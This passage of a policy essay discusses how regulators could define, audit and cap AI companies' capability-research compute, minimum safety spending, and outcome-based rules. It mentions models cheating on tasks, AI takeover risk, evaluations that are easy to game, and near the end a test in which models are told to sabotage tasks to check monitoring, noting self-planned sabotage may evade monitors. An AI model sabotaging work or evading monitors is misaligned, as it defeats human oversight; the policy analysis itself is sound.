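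Making development more expensive is a less reliable remedy. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that when competitors are alike, a higher price for compute improves safety only if performance grows faster than safety as companies use more resources. Subsidizing a developer that is much more worried about safety than its rivals usually helps, but subsidizing one that is only slightly more worried often makes the race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that with few competitors, extra resources can make each company safer, because it can afford both speed and safety. A levy on revenue could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry unless the government made companies spend the money on safety.

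Competition can lead AI companies to wait or pause rather than race. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that companies may wait too long because they want to learn from a rival's experiments at no cost to themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh find that two equally advanced companies can both pause out of self-interest, without government intervention, as long as their models are not too far beyond what safety research can handle. Past that point, they race. Even below it, both may still race if each expects the other to, so a common minimum for safety investment could help by giving each a reason to expect restraint from the other.

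## Whether safety spending can be defined, audited and made to count

A common minimum reassures two rivals only if each can check that the other is meeting it. This is difficult if the rule counts inputs, meaning the money, staff or computing power devoted to safety. A company can relabel work it was going to do anyway as safety work, and even accurately reported spending may not make its models safer.

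Computing power is probably the easiest input to check. Gan cites research showing that outsiders can detect and count it, and that a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, since the two can involve very similar experiments. Companies can also move computing power from one use to another. In a securities filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool".

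### Defining capability research

It may be easier to define the research that a rule should limit than the research it should encourage. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for rules that slow AI progress by restricting compute. They want a definition under which a large cut in compute for capabilities activities would slow progress substantially, even if companies adjust or re-describe their work to escape the label. They also want reasonable experts to agree on how to classify a project, even when they disagree about how useful it is.

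Counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would achieve all of this. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies some compute for safety research, and because serving outside customers spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their definition therefore excludes categories such as "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If it proves too hard to judge what belongs in these two categories, they suggest counting one or both as capabilities activities.

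They don't expect the definition to identify exactly which work improves AI. When in doubt, they would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than miss one that speeds up progress. They also don't think it matters how the definition treats work that uses very little compute.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could count as either safety or capabilities work. A project that looks for signs of hidden goals would presumably be a narrow safety activity. But if the same team discovered that part of the network did nothing useful, and the company used this to train a better model, the project would count as a capabilities activity under the preference for over-counting.

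Training a model to follow instructions would almost certainly count as capabilities work. It can make the model safer, because the model does fewer things nobody asked for, but it also makes the model more useful. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage in which a model learns to solve science problems, write code, and be honest and harmless. A company can't easily divide the compute for one training run among those goals.

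The case for excluding compute is much clearer for a classifier that only screens conversations for misuse. Excluding compute would be harder to justify if the company instead trained its main model to recognise misuse, because that training might also improve the model's general judgement.

### Auditing the use of compute

A definition is useful only if someone can check how a company applies it. Larsen and Dean, of the AI Futures Project, set out a four-step procedure.

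The company first logs everything that runs on its AI chips. For a research job, the log records its owner, chip-hours, code and data, and any other jobs it started. For customers' conversations, it also records whether the company trains on them. Logging only the main training run would miss too much. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining used 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and later training for reasoning.

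Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into capabilities and other work, partly with AI and partly by hand. The conversion matters because a company could give its safety researchers the worst machines. One OpenAI researcher said this had happened to the Superalignment team. If safety gets 10% of the chip-hours, but on chips a third as fast as the company's other chips, it gets only 3.6% of the computation. The conversion can be disputed, however. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that simple measures of chip performance have become a poor guide to how much compute AI systems have.

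The third step is a public disclosure, perhaps every two weeks. It would include the split, the method, an estimate of the error and short descriptions of, for example, 30 non-capabilities projects, picked at random in proportion to their compute. If a company had mislabelled a tenth of its non-capabilities compute, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. With 2% mislabelled, the chance would be 45% for a single disclosure but close to 100% over a year. The sample only helps if the descriptions are honest.

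Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, the auditor has to confirm both that the company used its recorded compute as it claims and that it has no unrecorded compute. Larsen and Dean also want companies to publish the figures where a false statement has consequences, first in the safety frameworks that California requires and later in financial disclosures. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the numbers more carefully.

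Their example shows a company's compute before and after it moves most of its capability research to other uses:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

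Larsen and Dean count customer use that feeds into training as capabilities, so the total for capabilities falls from 66% to 20%.

They don't think the basic procedure could withstand a company determined to cheat. They expect stronger auditing to limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported 20% for capabilities could really be using 26%, which is still far below 66%. But a company that reported 4% for other research could really be doing none. Such an audit could therefore confirm a large cut in capability research much more reliably than a small minimum for safety.

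### Capping capability research

A cap on capability research and a minimum for safety research can have very different effects. The company in the example could meet a 10% minimum for safety by taking 6 units of compute from customers, without cutting its capability research. Under a 15% cap on capabilities, it would have to move 51 units to other uses, but it could give them all to customers and add none to safety research.

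Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gives the main reason for wanting a cap in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had come to think that investing in risk prevention was not enough, and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so prevention could keep up.

Larsen and Dean estimate that their proposed 15% cap, if it began in January 2027, would delay by about a year an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself very rapidly. They think that delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to prepare a more durable policy.

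A year seems about right if compute keeps growing quickly. When a company's total compute triples every year, cutting the capabilities share from 66% to 15% sets its capabilities compute back about 16 months. By the end of the second year, 15% of the total is about twice as much compute as the company used for capabilities before the cap. To keep capabilities compute constant, regulators would have to lower the percentage every year.

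A cap on all capability research also has an advantage over delaying only large training runs. Lifland points out that researchers would keep finding better methods during such a delay. Those methods could cause a sudden jump in ability when training resumed, or someone could steal them before then.

Regulators could instead restrict which models a company uses for AI research, for example by allowing only models that are at least nine months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think a compute cap is about as good or slightly better. They would ideally want both, because the cap slows research immediately and the restriction on models has more benefit in the long term.

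None of these mechanisms has had much scrutiny yet. Leicht (2026) observes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that supporting slower AI development is easy, but defending any of the flawed ways to achieve it is much harder. Leicht still wants people to work out the details now, because policymakers may otherwise rush to adopt a bad version.

### Safety research that improves capabilities

Capability spillover is the extent to which safety research also makes models more capable. For example, a safety team might write 1,000 difficult hacking problems, with an automatic scorer, to test whether a model is dangerous. Another team could use the same problems and scorer in reinforcement learning to make the next model better at hacking.

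When safety research also advances capabilities, the net effect depends on where its compute comes from. Suppose each unit of compute in safety research advances capabilities 30% as much as a unit in capability research does. If a company moves 10 units from capability research to safety, capabilities lose the equivalent of 7 units instead of 10. If it moves 10 units from serving customers, capabilities gain the equivalent of 3 units, and in that case a minimum for safety research would slightly speed up the race.

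Larsen and Dean would prevent this by counting any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Work on the hacking problems would then use up part of the company's capped compute. This closes a large loophole, but it also discourages some valuable safety work, because a project that makes models both safer and more capable has to compete for that compute with projects that only make them more capable. Under a safety minimum, the same project would earn no credit.

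Ignoring work that needs little compute is also a weakness here, since writing the hacking problems might take almost none. The damage is limited because training a model on those problems would take a lot of compute, which would count towards the cap.

AI Futures suggests a way to avoid judging each project. A company would have to publish all the code and results from its minimum safety compute, with limited exceptions, and auditors would check only that it had done so. A company would be reluctant to use this compute to secretly improve its models, since its competitors would get the improvements too. But competitors would also get genuine safety research with large spillovers. Some safety research is also too dangerous to publish, such as a list of ways around a filter for biological weapons, so the exceptions would need some supervision.

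### What more spending buys

To find out whether spending makes AI safer, researchers would need to compare what many companies spend with how their models behave. Gray Swan has measured cheating by 20 models, but Anthropic's spending figure, 6% of research compute, covers only one company for one week. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, but outsiders don't know what Anthropic spent to achieve this, so they can't tell whether another company could buy the same improvement.

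Some safety gains are cheap. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude judges after each response whether the conversation is harmful. This adds only a short instruction and a few words of output, because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Anthropic has used it since June 2026 and found large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed.

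A rule that counted compute would give Anthropic almost no credit for this method. The method still creates work for people. In a million conversations of which 1,000 are harmful, it would catch 780 and wrongly flag 9,990 others, so about 93% of the flags would be false alarms. Better models should make better assessments, so progress in capabilities can also improve safety.

Expensive research may not produce anything a company can use. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind has moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to working more directly on problems that matter for safety, measuring its progress with experiments. A spending rule would have given the earlier work the same credit whether or not it succeeded, though that work was not necessarily wasted.

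The supply of good researchers and ideas also limits what extra spending can achieve. If all companies had to triple their safety research within a year, they would compete for the same experienced people, and much of the money might go into higher salaries. A minimum that rose over several years would give companies time to train more researchers.

AI could do some of this research, but it may help capability research first. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because they give clearer feedback and depend more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast comes from about a week's thought and a very uncertain model, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, a constant share for safety would lose much of its value. A company that gives safety 25% of its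 research effort does one unit of safety work for every three of capability work. If only the capability work becomes ten times faster, the ratio falls to one to 30, and the company would have to raise safety's share to 77% to restore it. The paper proposes that companies give safety researchers better access to AI tools than others get, which might help more than a larger budget.

### Requiring results

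Outcome rules require a company to demonstrate a level of safety and let it decide how much to spend. Anthropic set itself a goal of this kind in February 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it wanted an internal method for breaking its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. It was only moderately confident of succeeding because research is hard to predict. It reported reaching the goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system it had compared with recent bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers.

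Like negligence law, an outcome rule rewards a company for finding a cheaper or better safeguard. AI Futures gives the example of AI methods that are safer but ten times less efficient. A risk limit would give companies a reason to agree to use them, whereas a spending rule would give them no credit for the lost efficiency. Under a risk limit, a company with a very safe system could also advance faster and use its better models for safety research. AI Futures considers a risk limit enforced by outside assessors the best regime in principle, and mentions 1% existential risk a month as a possible limit, which would allow a risk of about 11% over a year.

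An outcome rule is only as good as its tests. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the claim that a model is safer than the previous one means only that it scored better on tests somebody built. Good tests are hard to build, and many are easy to game. New models are also harder to test. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some keep improving when they get far more compute for a task than they had in training. A tester who spends $100 per attempt may therefore miss something that a criminal could do with $10,000.

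Companies also influence what counts as passing. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, notes that AI companies still partly decide what "safe" means, when a test is conclusive and when to stop testing. EU officials have been able to demand documents and run their own evaluations since August 2026, but companies don't have to identify these decisions as choices they made. Martino Lena proposes a public list of these decisions, so that outsiders could compare companies even if the companies decide differently. Anthropic's red-teaming goal has a related problem, because the company chose both the goal and how to judge success.

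Input rules look better where the tests are poor. A regulator can require a company to work on a danger before anyone knows how to measure it, and some of the money can pay for developing ways to do so. An auditor can also check what share of compute goes to safety without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. AI Futures admits that risk assessments are subjective, which makes a risk limit more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

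However, the failed insurers and the Korean banks are reasons to worry that companies will do only the minimum. Keeping companies liable for the harm they cause would reduce this problem. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that federal law should be mainly a floor, that states should be free to go further, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from liability. A company that met its minimum but ignored an obvious danger could then still lose in court.

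### A minimum share with an outcome test

Lifland points out that even a rule about safeguards needs some limit on inputs, because the company has to stop something, such as a large training run, until the safeguards are in place. Someone must then verify that it has stopped, so an outcome rule needs much of the same compute audit as a spending rule.

A combined rule could require a company that uses 60 of its 100 units of compute for research to always give at least a tenth of that, 6 units, to safety research that it publishes. Before using a stronger model in its own research, the company would also have to pass a test. Outside assessors instruct the model to sabotage some of its tasks, and the company has to show that its monitoring catches at least 95% of the attempts. If it fails, it must cut its capability research from 54 units to 15 until it passes. Once it passes, only the minimum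 for safety research still applies.

The company now has a strong reason to find monitoring that works, because passing gives it back 39 units for capability research. It could spend very little on monitoring if that were enough to pass. The 6 units would support research that the test doesn't reward, including work on better tests.

This test is feasible because it doesn't require measuring a very rare event. If the monitoring catches all of 59 independent attempts, the assessors can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of attempts like those. They can't be as confident about sabotage that a model plans for itself, which may be harder to detect than sabotage it is instructed to carry out. They would also have to keep changing the tasks, or companies would build monitors that catch only the attempts in the test.
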